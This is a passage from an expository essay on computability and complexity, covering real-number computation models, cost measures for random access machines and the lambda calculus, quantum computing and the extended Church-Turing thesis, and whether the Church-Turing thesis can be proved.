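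The same difference between constants appears in neural networks. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks in which each unit repeatedly computes a weighted sum of other units' values, clipped to the range 0 to 1. With rational weights and unlimited precision, these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute, because the digits of a unit's value can serve as a stack. With arbitrary real weights and enough time, they can decide any set of strings, because a weight can store the answers as s does. Networks in practice have limited precision, which makes the number of steps more important. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can simulate any Turing machine with a fixed number of bits, provided that it can write as many intermediate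 symbols as it needs and look back over a long enough stretch of them. The length of that stretch limits what the transformer can compute, as the amount of tape limits a Turing machine.

### Approximations instead of exact numbers

In computable analysis, reading, writing and moving are still the only elementary operations. The machine receives a real number x as an endless sequence of fractions, the kth of which is within 2⁻ᵏ of x. It computes a function f if, for every n, it can produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of f(x) after reading finitely many of the fractions for x. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, find the idea in informal remarks that Émile Borel published in 1912. Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Daniel Lacombe made it precise in the 1950s.

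For example, a Blum-Shub-Smale machine cannot compute eˣ exactly, because along each computation path its output is a ratio of polynomials in x. But Braverman and Cook approximate eˣ for x between −1 and 1 by adding up terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ⋯. Suppose the answer must be within 2⁻ⁿ of eˣ, where n is at least 4. Stopping after the term xⁿ/n! causes an error of less than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Replacing x with a fraction within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ of x adds less than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, and so does rounding during the calculation, so the total error is less than 2⁻ⁿ.

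A machine that receives only approximations cannot test whether two numbers are equal. Suppose it reads only 0s for both x and y, and answers "equal" after ten fractions of each. It could have read the same fractions and given the same answer if y had been 2⁻²⁰, because 0 is close enough to 2⁻²⁰ to serve as each of its first ten approximations. If two numbers are different, however, the machine eventually reads fractions that are too far apart to approximate the same number.

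H. Gordon Rice proved that a Turing machine can't always decide whether two real numbers x and y are equal, even when it is given programs that compute them. For any program p, let x be 2⁻ᵐ if p halts after m steps, and 0 if p never halts. Running p for k steps approximates x to within 2⁻ᵏ, so x is a computable number. But a machine that could always decide whether x equals 0 would solve the halting problem.

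For similar reasons every computable function is continuous, which means that f(x) changes as little as one likes if x changes little enough. The machine reads only finitely many fractions before it gives its answer for f(x). If these are slightly more accurate than they need to be, they are also acceptable approximations to every number x′ close enough to x. The machine's answer must then be within 2⁻ⁿ of both f(x) and f(x′), so these differ by at most twice 2⁻ⁿ. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is therefore not computable near the jump.

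An oracle for questions about whole numbers would not change this, because the argument does not depend on what the machine does with the fractions it has read. Conversely, Neumann and Pauly (2016) note in *A topological view on algebraic computation models* that every continuous function is computable with some oracle. The machine cannot compute discontinuous functions, however powerful it is otherwise, because it never has the entire real number.

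### Why decimal digits fail

A machine that reads and writes real numbers as decimal digits cannot even multiply by 3, although the digits of a number also approximate it more and more closely.

When a machine multiplies 0.333… by 3, the correct output is either 0.999… or 1.000…, which both equal 1. When the machine prints its first digit, it has read only finitely many 3s, say three. If it has printed 0, the next digit of the input may be 4, and the output should have started with 1, because 3 × 0.3334 = 1.0002. If it has printed 1, the next digit may be 2, and the output should have started with 0, because 3 × 0.3332 = 0.9996. If it keeps waiting for a digit other than 3, it never prints anything. Schröder (2020) gives this proof in *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* and notes that multiplying by 2 causes no such problem. In doubling, a digit carries 1 to the place on its left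 exactly when it is 5 or more, so the machine never has to look more than one digit ahead.

Addition, for example of 0.333… and 0.666…, fails in the same way. Hamkins and Nenu point out that no procedure can turn every pair of programs that print the digits of a and b into a program that prints the digits of a + b. This is awkward for Turing's 1936 definition, under which a number is computable if a machine can print its digits.

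Turing identified the difficulty, using a different example, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction* (1937). For any machine H, he defined a number α that equals 1/2 if H never prints 0. If H first prints 0 at its mth configuration, α is smaller than 1/2 by 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾. Running H for longer gives fractions that enclose α more tightly. But the first binary digit of α is 1 if H never prints 0, since Turing wrote 1/2 as 0.1000… rather than 0.0111…, and it is 0 if H does print 0. A general rule for turning approximations into digits would therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, which Turing had already proved impossible.

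Yet every number with computable approximations also has computable digits. If the number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, its binary digits are eventually all 0, and some machine prints them. Otherwise, close enough approximations determine every digit. So the 1936 definition covers the right numbers, but someone who has only the approximations may not know which case applies, and therefore which machine to use. Turing gave the example of Euler's constant, which mathematicians could approximate as closely as they liked without knowing whether it was such a fraction.

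His solution used overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. After a whole-number part, the rth digit adds (2/3)ʳ if it is 1 and subtracts (2/3)ʳ if it is 0. The remaining digits can bring the sum to any value from −2/3 to 2 if the first digit is 1, and from −2 to 2/3 if it is 0. A sum near 0 can therefore start with either digit, and a rough approximation is enough to choose one. With 1/2 in place of 2/3, the original problem would return because the two ranges, 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, would meet only at 0.

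### Do the two approaches conflict?

The two models disagree about some very simple functions. In the following table, s is the constant that stores the halting problem.

| Function or test | Blum-Shub-Smale machine | Computable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | computable | computable |
| x rounded down to a whole number | computable | not computable |
| Is x equal to y? | computable | not computable |
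| √x | not computable | computable |
| eˣ | not computable | computable |
| the constant function with value s | computable | not computable |

Adding √x to the elementary operations of the Blum-Shub-Smale machine would change which functions it computes. Neumann and Pauly point out that adding division, or replacing tests for equality with tests for order, also changes which functions it computes. The functions that Turing machines compute depend much less on such choices. The Church-Turing thesis is supported by the fact that different definitions of computability agree on the same functions. Definitions based on exact arithmetic lack this agreement, so anyone proposing a version of the thesis for exact real numbers would first have to justify choosing one list of operations over the others.

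In *Unrealistic Models for Realistic Computations*, Papayannopoulos argues that the choice of model depends on the purpose of a foundation for scientific computing. If the purpose is to explain what a person or machine can compute by an effective method, computable analysis is the right framework, because its steps are those of a Turing machine. If the purpose is to help people compare numerical algorithms, the exact model is often more convenient. Gherardi (2011) traces both traditions to Turing's work, which included a 1948 study of how errors affect the solution of linear equations.

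The exact model works well in practice when rounding errors stay small. Papayannopoulos takes two conditions for this from Henryk Woźniakowski. The algorithm must be stable, meaning that it does not greatly magnify small errors, and

C · u · μ ≤ ε.

Here u is the relative error of a single rounding, C measures how rounding errors accumulate, μ measures how sensitive the problem is to small changes in its input, and ε is the error the user will accept. Suppose u is 10⁻¹⁶, C is 100 and ε is 10⁻⁶. A problem with μ = 10⁶ easily meets the condition, since the product uCμ is 10⁻⁸. With μ = 10¹⁴ the product is 1, far larger than ε, and a calculation that would be perfect in exact arithmetic may give a useless answer on a computer.

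This makes the exact model a good guide to the running time of many algorithms, but not to what is computable. The Mandelbrot set illustrates this limitation. In computable analysis, a set in the plane is computable if some program can draw it at any resolution. For each pixel, the program must output "yes" if the set touches the pixel and "no" if the set is clearly some distance away, and it may output either in between. The curve y = eˣ and the Koch snowflake are computable in this sense. When Braverman and Cook wrote, it was not known whether the Mandelbrot set is too, although Peter Hertling had shown that it is if a major conjecture about the set is true. If it is not computable, every program for drawing it gets some detail wrong, but the theorem about exact machines does not imply this.

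The gap between the models is also limited. A machine that works with approximations can simulate a Blum-Shub-Smale machine whose constants are computable, as long as it may revise its answers. It treats the two numbers in each comparison as equal, then goes back and makes a correction if they turn out to differ. A computation that halts makes only finitely many comparisons, so the corrections eventually stop, although no general method can determine when the last one has been made. Neumann and Pauly prove an exact version of this bound.

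Changing the comparison operation can also bring the models together. *computing over the reals*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, describes work by John Tucker and Jeffery Zucker on algebraic models in which all the basic operations are continuous. For example, a comparison in such a model can give no answer when the two numbers are equal. Under broad conditions, these models compute the same functions as machines that work with approximations.

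## How much does the choice change the number of steps?

Adding an operation that a Turing machine could already carry out does not change which functions a model computes, but it can greatly change how many steps it takes to compute them. The Church-Turing thesis does not cover this difference because it puts no limit on time. The number of steps matters to people who want the answer to a calculation, so computer scientists have looked for a version of the thesis that takes it into account.

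### Palindromes on one tape and on two

A palindrome is a string that reads the same backwards, such as abba. A Turing machine with two tapes, each with its own scanned square, can recognise a palindrome of n letters in about 3n steps. It copies the input onto the second tape, returns to the start of the first, and compares the copies while moving right on the first tape and left on the second.

A machine with one tape has to move back and forth along it, as it does when it compares two long numerals. On each round trip it matches the first remaining letter with the last and erases both. The trips get shorter as letters are erased, and together they take about n²/2 steps for a string of n letters. For 1,000 letters, that is about 500,000 steps instead of 3,000.

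Frederick Hennie proved in 1965 that every one-tape machine that recognizes palindromes needs a number of steps at least proportional to n². One version of the proof uses strings that consist of a word w made of m a's and b's, then m c's, and then w backwards. For each boundary between two c's, there is a list of the states in which the machine crosses it. If two different words w and v gave the same list at a boundary, the machine would also accept the string that starts with w and ends with v backwards, which is not a palindrome, because it would behave on the left part of the tape as it does for w and on the right part as it does for v. The 2ᵐ possible words therefore need 2ᵐ different lists at each of the m − 1 boundaries. Since the machine has a fixed number of states, most of these lists must have a length at least proportional to m. Every crossing is a step, so some string takes a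 number of steps at least proportional to m².

A second tape makes a real but limited difference to the number of steps. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) cites the standard results that a computation taking T steps on a machine with any number of tapes can be done in about T log T steps with two tapes and about T² steps with one.

### The extended Church-Turing thesis

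An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n⁵. The extended Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every reasonable model of computation with at most polynomial slowdown. If a model solves a problem in n³ steps and the simulation squares that number, the Turing machine takes n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. Under this thesis, the choice of a reasonable model can change the exact power, but not whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a Turing machine can answer in polynomial time.

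In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently suggested that polynomial time could make the informal notion of a feasible computation exact. Cobham noted that P is the same for different kinds of Turing machine. Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for pairing off as many points of a network as possible, which mathematicians could previously do only by exhaustive search. The claim that the feasible problems are exactly those in P is now called the Cobham-Edmonds thesis.

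The length of the input matters in this definition. Computing the nth Fibonacci number takes only n additions, but writing down the answer takes a number of steps exponential in the length of the input. If n is a million, the input has 20 binary digits and the answer has about 694,000.

One objection is that an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless. Ladha and colleagues reply that such algorithms hardly ever occur for problems that people care about. Once somebody finds a polynomial-time algorithm, others usually improve it. The first one for factoring polynomials, for example, took about n⁸ steps, and the best now takes about n³. A lower limit such as n² would not work either, because a feasible method that uses another feasible method should still be feasible, and if each step of one n²-step algorithm calls another, the total is n⁴. But applying this principle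 enough times leads to n¹⁰⁰, so it cannot be entirely true of feasibility in the ordinary sense.

Ladha and colleagues also ask whether Turing's analysis of the human calculator could establish the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. If the calculator has only a feasible amount of paper and time, the argument still leads to a Turing machine that takes a feasible number of steps, but it does not show that "feasible" means polynomial. They believe that no such argument could, because it would also have to settle whether a calculator who may toss coins can solve more problems in polynomial time, which is an open question. This goes too far, because Turing analysed a calculator without a coin and did not have to decide what a coin would add. An analysis of feasible calculation could leave out the coin too. But nobody has found one that leads to P, so the case for P rests on its convenience and on experience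 with algorithms.

The word "reasonable" in the extended thesis causes a similar problem. According to Ladha and colleagues, researchers in practice call a model reasonable if they have proved that a Turing machine can simulate it with polynomial slowdown. That makes the thesis true by definition. To be informative, the thesis needs an independent standard for "reasonable", for example that the number of steps roughly matches the time a real device would take. Some models with ordinary operations fail this standard.

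### Multiplication as a single step

A random access machine resembles an ordinary computer. It has unlimited numbered registers, each holding a whole number of any size, and it can access any register directly, without moving along a tape. Under unit cost, every instruction counts as one step, however large the numbers are.

If the machine can only add and subtract, counting each operation as one step (unit cost) distorts the total only slightly. Adding a number to itself makes it one binary digit longer, so 30 additions starting from 2 give a number with 32 digits. A machine that can multiply can also square a number, which roughly doubles its length. Starting from 2, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and after 30 squarings the number is 2 to the power 2³⁰. It has 1,073,741,825 binary digits, so a Turing machine would need more than a billion steps just to write it down.

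Such a long number can hold an entire truth table. The column for each letter of a formula becomes a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A machine that also has bitwise operations can apply "and" or "or" to each pair of corresponding digits of two numbers. With two letters, subtracting a column from 1111 negates it, and X → Y is the bitwise "or" of the negation of X with Y. Evaluating ((A → B) → A) → A for every row then takes three rounds of these operations.

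| Formula | Column as a binary number |
|---|---|
| A | 1100 |
| B | 1010 |
| A → B | 1011 |
| (A → B) → A | 1100 |
| ((A → B) → A) → A | 1111 |

The last number consists entirely of 1s, so the formula is a tautology. With 30 letters, each column has more than a billion digits, but the machine still computes each "or" in one step. Multiplication builds the columns quickly by repeating a pattern. In binary, 10 times 101 is 1010, and 1010 times 10001 is 10101010. Each multiplication doubles the length, so a column takes about 30 multiplications. The whole test takes a few thousand steps at most for a formula of moderate length. No known algorithm lets a Turing machine decide in polynomial time whether any given formula is a tautology.

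Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon proved in 1974 that these machines can solve in polynomial time every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial space, which means using a polynomial number of squares with no limit on time. A Turing machine restricted in this way has exponentially many configurations. A single number can record which configurations lead to which others in one step. From this number, the random access machine computes which configurations lead to which others in two steps, then four, then eight. A polynomial number of doublings is enough to cover an exponentially long computation.

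Multiplication alone doesn't have this effect, as results collected in *A Computation Model with Automatic Functions and Relations as Primitive Operations* (2022) show. A machine with only unit-cost addition and multiplication solves nothing in polynomial time that a Turing machine with coin tosses could not. Arnold Schönhage proved that adding division lets the machine solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a Turing machine can check in polynomial time. *Program algebra for random access machine programs* (2020) proves that machines with bitwise operations, but without multiplication, division or shifts of the digits, solve exactly the problems in P in polynomial time.

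| Operations that cost one step | Problems solved in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, bitwise logic | exactly P |
| Addition, multiplication | no more than a Turing machine with coin tosses |
| Addition, multiplication, division | all of NP, and possibly more |
| Addition, multiplication, bitwise logic | exactly those solvable in polynomial space |

The trouble comes from combining an operation that makes numbers very long with one that accesses their individual digits. If a machine can only add and multiply, its huge numbers are hard to exploit. For example, comparing two numbers' remainders after division by a random prime shows with near certainty whether they are equal, without writing the numbers out.

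Brand (2013), in *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers*, found a mistake in a published proof that polynomial space is also enough to simulate such machines, even when they can shift a number's digits by any distance in one step. Brand's new proof uses only the positions where a digit differs from the one to its right. There can be exponentially many of these positions, but a Turing machine can describe any one of them in polynomial space and work out the digits there as needed.

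Brand proved that a machine with division as well as shifts can answer some undecidable questions in a fixed number of steps, including whether a given program halts, if it also receives a large enough extra number. The number needs no other special property. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because no program can work out how large the number has to be.

### Charging for the length of numbers

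The standard remedy is logarithmic cost, which counts one step for each digit an instruction handles. Cook and Reckhow proposed this in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (1973) for a machine with addition and subtraction, because real computers store numbers in words of a fixed length, so a number n takes about log n words. The digits of a register's address also count when the program has to look the address up. If the machine also has multiplication and its steps are counted this way, the last of the 30 squarings takes more than half a billion steps, and multiplication no longer provides a shortcut for truth tables.

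If a computation on a random access machine has logarithmic cost T, a Turing machine with several tapes can simulate it in about T² steps. The Turing machine keeps a list of the registers in use, with the address and contents of each. Every digit on the list added to the logarithmic cost when it was written, so the list's length is at most proportional to T. Simulating each instruction takes a few passes along the list, and there are at most T instructions.

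The same method takes about T³ steps under unit cost, as long as the random access machine cannot multiply. After T additions, a number is at most about T digits longer than the numbers it started from. The random access machine uses at most T registers, so the list is about T² digits long, and the Turing machine goes through it T times. In the other direction, a random access machine can simulate T steps of a Turing machine at a cost of about T log T. The extended thesis therefore holds for both ways of counting.

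Cook and Reckhow left multiplication out because a program can do it quickly with additions. To multiply by 13, for example, it can double the other number three times, then add 1, 4 and 8 times that number. The number of additions is at most about twice the number of binary digits in the multiplier. A single multiplication therefore takes few additions, but logarithmic cost rules out a long series of multiplications whose results keep doubling in length.

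### Counting substitutions in the lambda calculus

Substitution, the only elementary operation of the lambda calculus, can also double the size of its data in one step, as when λy.y y acts on a term. Three such doublings, one inside another, act on a variable x as follows:

(λy.(λz.(λw.w w) (z z)) (y y)) x

→ (λz.(λw.w w) (z z)) (x x)

→ (λw.w w) ((x x) (x x))

→ ((x x) (x x)) ((x x) (x x))

The result contains eight copies of x after three steps. A similar term with 30 doublings is about ten times as long but produces more than a billion copies after 30 steps.

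For this reason, *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus* dismissed the number of substitutions as "just too naïve" a measure of time and also counted the size of the terms, much as logarithmic cost counts the length of numbers. But Accattoli and Dal Lago (2016), in *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed*, proved that the number of substitutions up to the normal form is a fair measure of time after all, if one always reduces the leftmost outermost part of the term. A Turing machine can produce a compact form of the result in a number of steps polynomial in the number of substitutions and the length of the original term.

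The machine avoids the explosion by sharing, which means that it stores an argument once and refers to it by name instead of copying it. After the three doublings, it holds

w w, where w = z z, z = y y and y = x.

Each doubling adds one short definition. With 30 doublings, the machine stores 30 definitions instead of a billion copies.

The hard part is deciding when to replace a name with what it stands for. If the machine always did this, it would write out the billion copies, but if it never did, it could leave a function unapplied. Accattoli and Dal Lago's method makes a replacement only if it helps create a new substitution step in the lambda calculus. In the example no replacement does, so the machine stops with the definitions unexpanded. If x instead stands for the identity function λv.v, every copy of x in function position has an argument to act on. The machine then has to make exponentially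 many replacements, but the lambda calculus also takes exponentially many steps, so the measure is still fair.

A compact result is of little use if one has to expand it to read it. Accattoli and Dal Lago rely on algorithms that test in polynomial time, without expanding anything, whether two compact terms stand for the same normal form. For a yes-or-no question, the machine only has to compare the result with the short terms for "yes" and "no". One can therefore define P by counting substitutions, without mentioning Turing machines.

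Sharing cannot solve this problem when each multiplication counts as one step. "2 squared 30 times" is a short description of a very long number, but a bitwise operation can then act on all of its digits in one step. In the lambda calculus, one step can copy a large term, but each later substitution that uses one of the copies counts as a separate step.

The order of reduction also matters. Jean-Jacques Lévy defined an optimal strategy that avoids repeating work by reducing all related copies of a term together, and counts this as one step. Andrea Asperti and Harry Mairson proved in 1998 that this count is not a fair measure of time. For some terms it grows only polynomially, while the work needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

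### Measuring space

The usual standard is stricter for space than for time, allowing a simulation to use only a constant factor more space than the original computation. The simplest measure of space in the lambda calculus is the size of the largest term that occurs. Forster, Fabian Kunze and Marc Roth showed in 2020 that, for a version of the calculus, this measure is fair and so is the number of substitutions as a measure of time. A single simulation meets both standards by switching between a method that copies terms and one that shares them. This is surprising because space measured this way can be exponentially larger than time, which is impossible on a Turing machine because each new square takes at least one step to reach.

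The size of the largest term always includes the input, which is a drawback because some computations need much less space than their input takes up. For example, a machine that can read its input but not write on it can recognise palindromes by keeping track of two positions, one moving in from each end. For a string of a million letters, each position takes only 20 binary digits. Measuring such small amounts of space requires counting the working memory separately from the input, but the lambda calculus doesn't distinguish between a program and its data.

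*Reasonable Space for the λ-Calculus, Logarithmically* (Accattoli, Dal Lago and Vanoni, 2022) solves this problem by measuring the memory used by a particular machine that evaluates lambda terms. The machine leaves the original term unchanged, refers to parts of it by their positions, and discards working data as soon as the data is no longer needed. It also does without the links that most such machines use to connect and share data. A link into a memory with n cells needs about log n digits, so linking n cells takes about n log n digits. The squares of a tape need no links because they lie side by side.

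Sharing saves time by storing links, but these links make a strict account of space impossible. Without them, the machine takes exponentially more steps on some terms than there are substitutions. Accattoli and colleagues therefore measure time by the machine's own steps when they measure space strictly.

### Elementary operations of a quantum computer

Quantum computers are the most serious challenge to the extended thesis. A quantum computer works on qubits, which are physical systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. The state of n qubits assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Measuring the qubits produces one of these strings, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude's absolute value.

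The elementary operations are gates that act on one or two qubits at a time. A common choice is the following:

- The Hadamard gate turns 0 into a state with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. It turns 1 into a state with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2.
- The T gate leaves the amplitude of 0 alone and multiplies the amplitude of 1 by a fixed complex number, which turns it by 45 degrees in the complex plane.
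- The controlled-NOT gate flips its second qubit if its first qubit is 1.

Applying a Hadamard gate to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. But applying a second Hadamard gate before measurement returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. A second coin toss cannot undo the first in this way. Quantum algorithms arrange such cancellations to make wrong answers unlikely.

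Restricting each gate to one or two qubits serves the same purpose as Turing's bound on the number of squares the calculator can observe. If one gate could act on all n qubits in any way that quantum mechanics allows, it could compute any function of n digits in a single step. A single program that runs in polynomial time must also generate the gates for every input length. Otherwise, the circuit for each length could have the answers to an undecidable problem built into it, as Ladha and colleagues point out for ordinary circuits.

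The exact choice of gates hardly affects the number of steps, since replacing one set with another causes only polynomial slowdown. In the 1990s, Robert Solovay and Alexei Kitaev independently proved that if a finite set of gates and their inverses can approximate every gate on one qubit to any accuracy, it can do so with short sequences. In a common version of the proof, each round makes the sequence five times as long and increases the number of correct digits by half, so the length grows as about the fourth power of the number of correct digits. Errors in successive gates at most add up, so a computation with a million gates has a total error of at most 1 percent if each gate is accurate to eight decimal places.

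This theorem assumes that the gates to be approximated are acceptable. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved in 1997 that a quantum computer with arbitrary amplitudes could solve undecidable problems in polynomial time, because the digits of a gate's angle can store answers, as a real constant can in a Blum-Shub-Smale machine. Computer scientists therefore require amplitudes whose digits a Turing machine can calculate in polynomial time.

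With this requirement, quantum computers compute no new functions. A Turing machine can simulate one by tracking all 2ⁿ amplitudes to sufficient accuracy, which takes exponential time. It can also compute each amplitude by adding its contributions one at a time, which takes even longer but needs only polynomial space. Quantum computers are therefore consistent with the Church-Turing thesis, but they may violate the extended thesis.

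### Shor's algorithm

In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits a whole number N into factors in polynomial time. It relies on a fact about remainders. Choose a number a that has no common factor with N, and divide a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders eventually repeat. For N = 21 and a = 2, they are

2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, …

The period is 6, so 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, and 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. Since 2⁶ − 1 = (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 · 9, the greatest common divisors of 21 with 7 and 9 give its factors, 7 and 3. If the period is odd or these divisors are 1 and N, one tries another a.

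An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find the period, which may be almost as large as N. The quantum computer gives equal amplitudes to a very large range of exponents x and calculates the remainder of aˣ for all of them together. The algorithm then applies a Fourier transform, a series of gates after which nearly all amplitudes cancel except at numbers that reveal the period. Measuring before this step would give only one random exponent and its remainder. The total number of gates grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits in N. Ladha and colleagues note that no known algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on a classical computer.

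This does not refute the extended thesis, because someone may still find a fast classical algorithm for factoring. Proving that none exists would be very hard. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space. Proving that one of these problems is not in P would therefore also prove that P is smaller than PSPACE, which is a famous open problem. But if factoring is as hard for classical computers as it seems and large quantum computers can be built, the extended thesis is false.

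Some computer scientists accept this reasoning and reject quantum computers instead. According to Ladha and colleagues, Leonid Levin takes the extended thesis as a reason to believe that they cannot be built. Gil Kalai instead gives physical reasons why they will fail, and concludes from these that the thesis is true. Levin's argument is weak because the evidence for the extended thesis comes from classical machines and gives little reason to think the thesis holds for devices that work differently. Kalai's argument depends on how noise affects qubits, which experiments can test.

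In 2019, a team at Google reported that a chip with 53 qubits had sampled from the output of random circuits in 200 seconds, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. Other researchers later did the same task on ordinary processors in hours. In 2024, Google researchers reported spreading one qubit's worth of information over grids of physical qubits. The error rate roughly halved with each step up in grid size, from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 to 7 by 7. Quantum error correction needs errors to fall in this way to work on a large scale, so the result counts against the view that noise will always prevent large-scale quantum computing.

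An experiment with a fixed number of qubits cannot directly refute the extended thesis, because the thesis is about how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer. Experiments can only show whether anything prevents larger machines from working. Many computer scientists have already revised the thesis to claim that a quantum computer, rather than a Turing machine, can simulate every reasonable model with polynomial slowdown.

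### Deriving the extended thesis from axioms

In *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Dershowitz and Falkovich prove a version of the extended thesis for classical algorithms that do one thing after another. They start from Gurevich's postulates for algorithms, which among other things limit how much of its data an algorithm can examine in one step. They add requirements on the data and on what counts as a step. An algorithm may build new data from old using a fixed list of constructors, such as adding a letter to a string. It may also look up stored values and test whether two items are equal. Any other operation, such as multiplication, needs its own program, and every step of that program counts.

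Even these operations allow exponential growth. The instruction t := f(t, t) replaces t with an item that contains two copies of the old t. If t starts as 0, the first two results are f(0, 0) and f(f(0, 0), f(0, 0)). Each step doubles the number of 0s, so after 30 steps the item written out in full has more than a billion.

Dershowitz and Falkovich avoid this growth by sharing, as in the lambda calculus. Their simulation stores each different item once, as a node in a graph with links to its parts. Each repetition of t := f(t, t) adds one node with two links to the old t, so t has 31 nodes after 30 steps. To test whether two items are equal, the simulation checks whether they are the same node. Dershowitz and Falkovich also measure the input by counting its different parts, so f(c, c) has size 2 and f(c, d) has size 3. Otherwise an algorithm could appear fast merely because its input was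 written out at unnecessary length.

A fixed algorithm can add only a limited number of nodes in one step. After T steps on an input of size n, the graph therefore has at most about n + T nodes, up to constant factors, and a link to any of them needs only about log(n + T) digits. This lets a random access machine carry out each step quickly, and a Turing machine can simulate the random access machine. According to Dershowitz and Falkovich, the total slowdown is little more than cubic.

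The proof explains why the extended thesis holds for so many models. A step that examines and adds only a bounded amount of data cannot involve an exponential amount of work. But the proof does not independently show that these are the right steps to count. Dershowitz and Falkovich exclude multiplication from the basic operations because computer scientists would not normally count it as a single step. The same judgement led Cook and Reckhow to use logarithmic cost.

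They also acknowledge some gaps. Testing large items for equality in one step may be unrealistic, although counting the test as more steps would only make the simulation look faster by comparison. Their simulation never frees memory, so it establishes nothing about space. The limit on how much an algorithm can do in one step excludes large-scale parallel computation, in which they include quantum computers. The proof therefore covers the classical sequential algorithms, for which hardly anyone doubted the extended thesis, and does not settle whether Shor's algorithm is a counterexample to the thesis.

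## Can the thesis be proved?

Dershowitz and Falkovich derived the extended thesis for sequential algorithms from Gurevich's postulates, a short list of properties that every such algorithm arguably has. The most ambitious attempt to prove the Church-Turing thesis itself rests on the same postulates. Many logicians think the thesis cannot be proved, because it equates an informal notion with a formal one.

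### An informal notion and an exact one

Kleene wrote in 1952 that the thesis "cannot be proved" because effective calculability is a vague, intuitive notion. The philosopher Janet Folina finds the evidence for the thesis convincing but agrees that nobody can prove that an informal notion has a single exact equivalent. The logician László Kalmár, whom Boker and Dershowitz quote along with Folina, objected even to attempting a proof. He thought concepts such as effective calculability "must remain pre-mathematical ones" because what falls under them keeps changing as mathematics develops.

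Kalmár also did not require a single method to work for all inputs of a function. The steps could depend on the input in any way, as long as there were finitely many. This drops the condition that an effective method is a finite list of instructions fixed in advance. Without some such condition, every function would count as effectively calculable, because for each number n there is a method that consists of writing down f(n).

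Turing did not think the thesis could be proved either. In 1954 he remarked of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", since its status lies somewhere between a theorem and a definition. In handwritten notes he compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough in ordinary life, though they may not know whether rhubarb and tomatoes are vegetables or fruits.

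In 1990 the logician Elliott Mendelson replied that mathematicians already accept a proof of half the thesis, the claim that every recursive function is effectively calculable. Anyone can calculate zero, successors and projections. Given methods for some functions, anyone can carry out a composition, a primitive recursion or a search that uses them. Mendelson called this "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", although it involves the informal notion. He added that the exact side of the thesis is less clear than it looks. For example, mathematicians define functions as sets of ordered pairs, but the concept of a set is no clearer than that of a function.

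Mendelson's example shows that a vague term can appear in a proof, but the hard direction needs a different kind of argument. For the easy direction, one only has to recognize certain methods as effective, just as one can be sure that a carrot is a vegetable. For the hard direction, one has to find properties that every effective method has, including the doubtful cases, and then prove that a procedure with these properties computes only recursive functions. This does not require an exact definition of "effective".

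Turing's analysis of the human calculator already has this form, and Gandy considered it "quite as rigorous as many accepted mathematical proofs". Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more cautious. A calculator who obeys Turing's restrictions provably computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot, but nobody has shown with mathematical certainty that all human calculation obeys those restrictions. Other attempts at a proof start from different properties or state Turing's more exactly.

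### Church's assumption about steps

In Church's first argument in 1936, an algorithm for a function F takes a number n and produces a series of expressions until one can tell that the series has ended and read off the value F(n). If every expression has a number, one function gives the next expression and another determines whether the series has ended. If both functions are recursive, then so is F, because an unbounded search finds the end of the series, just as it finds the step at which a Turing machine halts.

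Church was entitled to assume only that these two functions are effectively calculable, but he took this to mean that they are recursive. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg called this the "stumbling block" of the argument. Someone who believes that a non-recursive function g is effectively calculable could propose an algorithm whose only step is to apply g. Church's assumption excludes this algorithm without justification, although the argument was meant to rule out exactly this kind of counterexample.

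Church's argument from provability makes the same assumption about the rules of a logic. Sieg called the reasoning "semi-circular". Copeland finds this too harsh, because Church did not appeal to his own thesis to justify the assumption.

### Computation as deduction

Turing also argued from provability. He used one particular logic, Hilbert's first-order calculus, so he did not have to assume, as Church did, that the rules are recursive. He considered sequences whose digits one can derive one by one in this calculus. Its rules are known, so Turing could describe a machine that finds all the calculus's provable formulas. For each digit in turn, the machine searches until it finds the formula that gives it. But the argument covers only calculations that people can express in this calculus.

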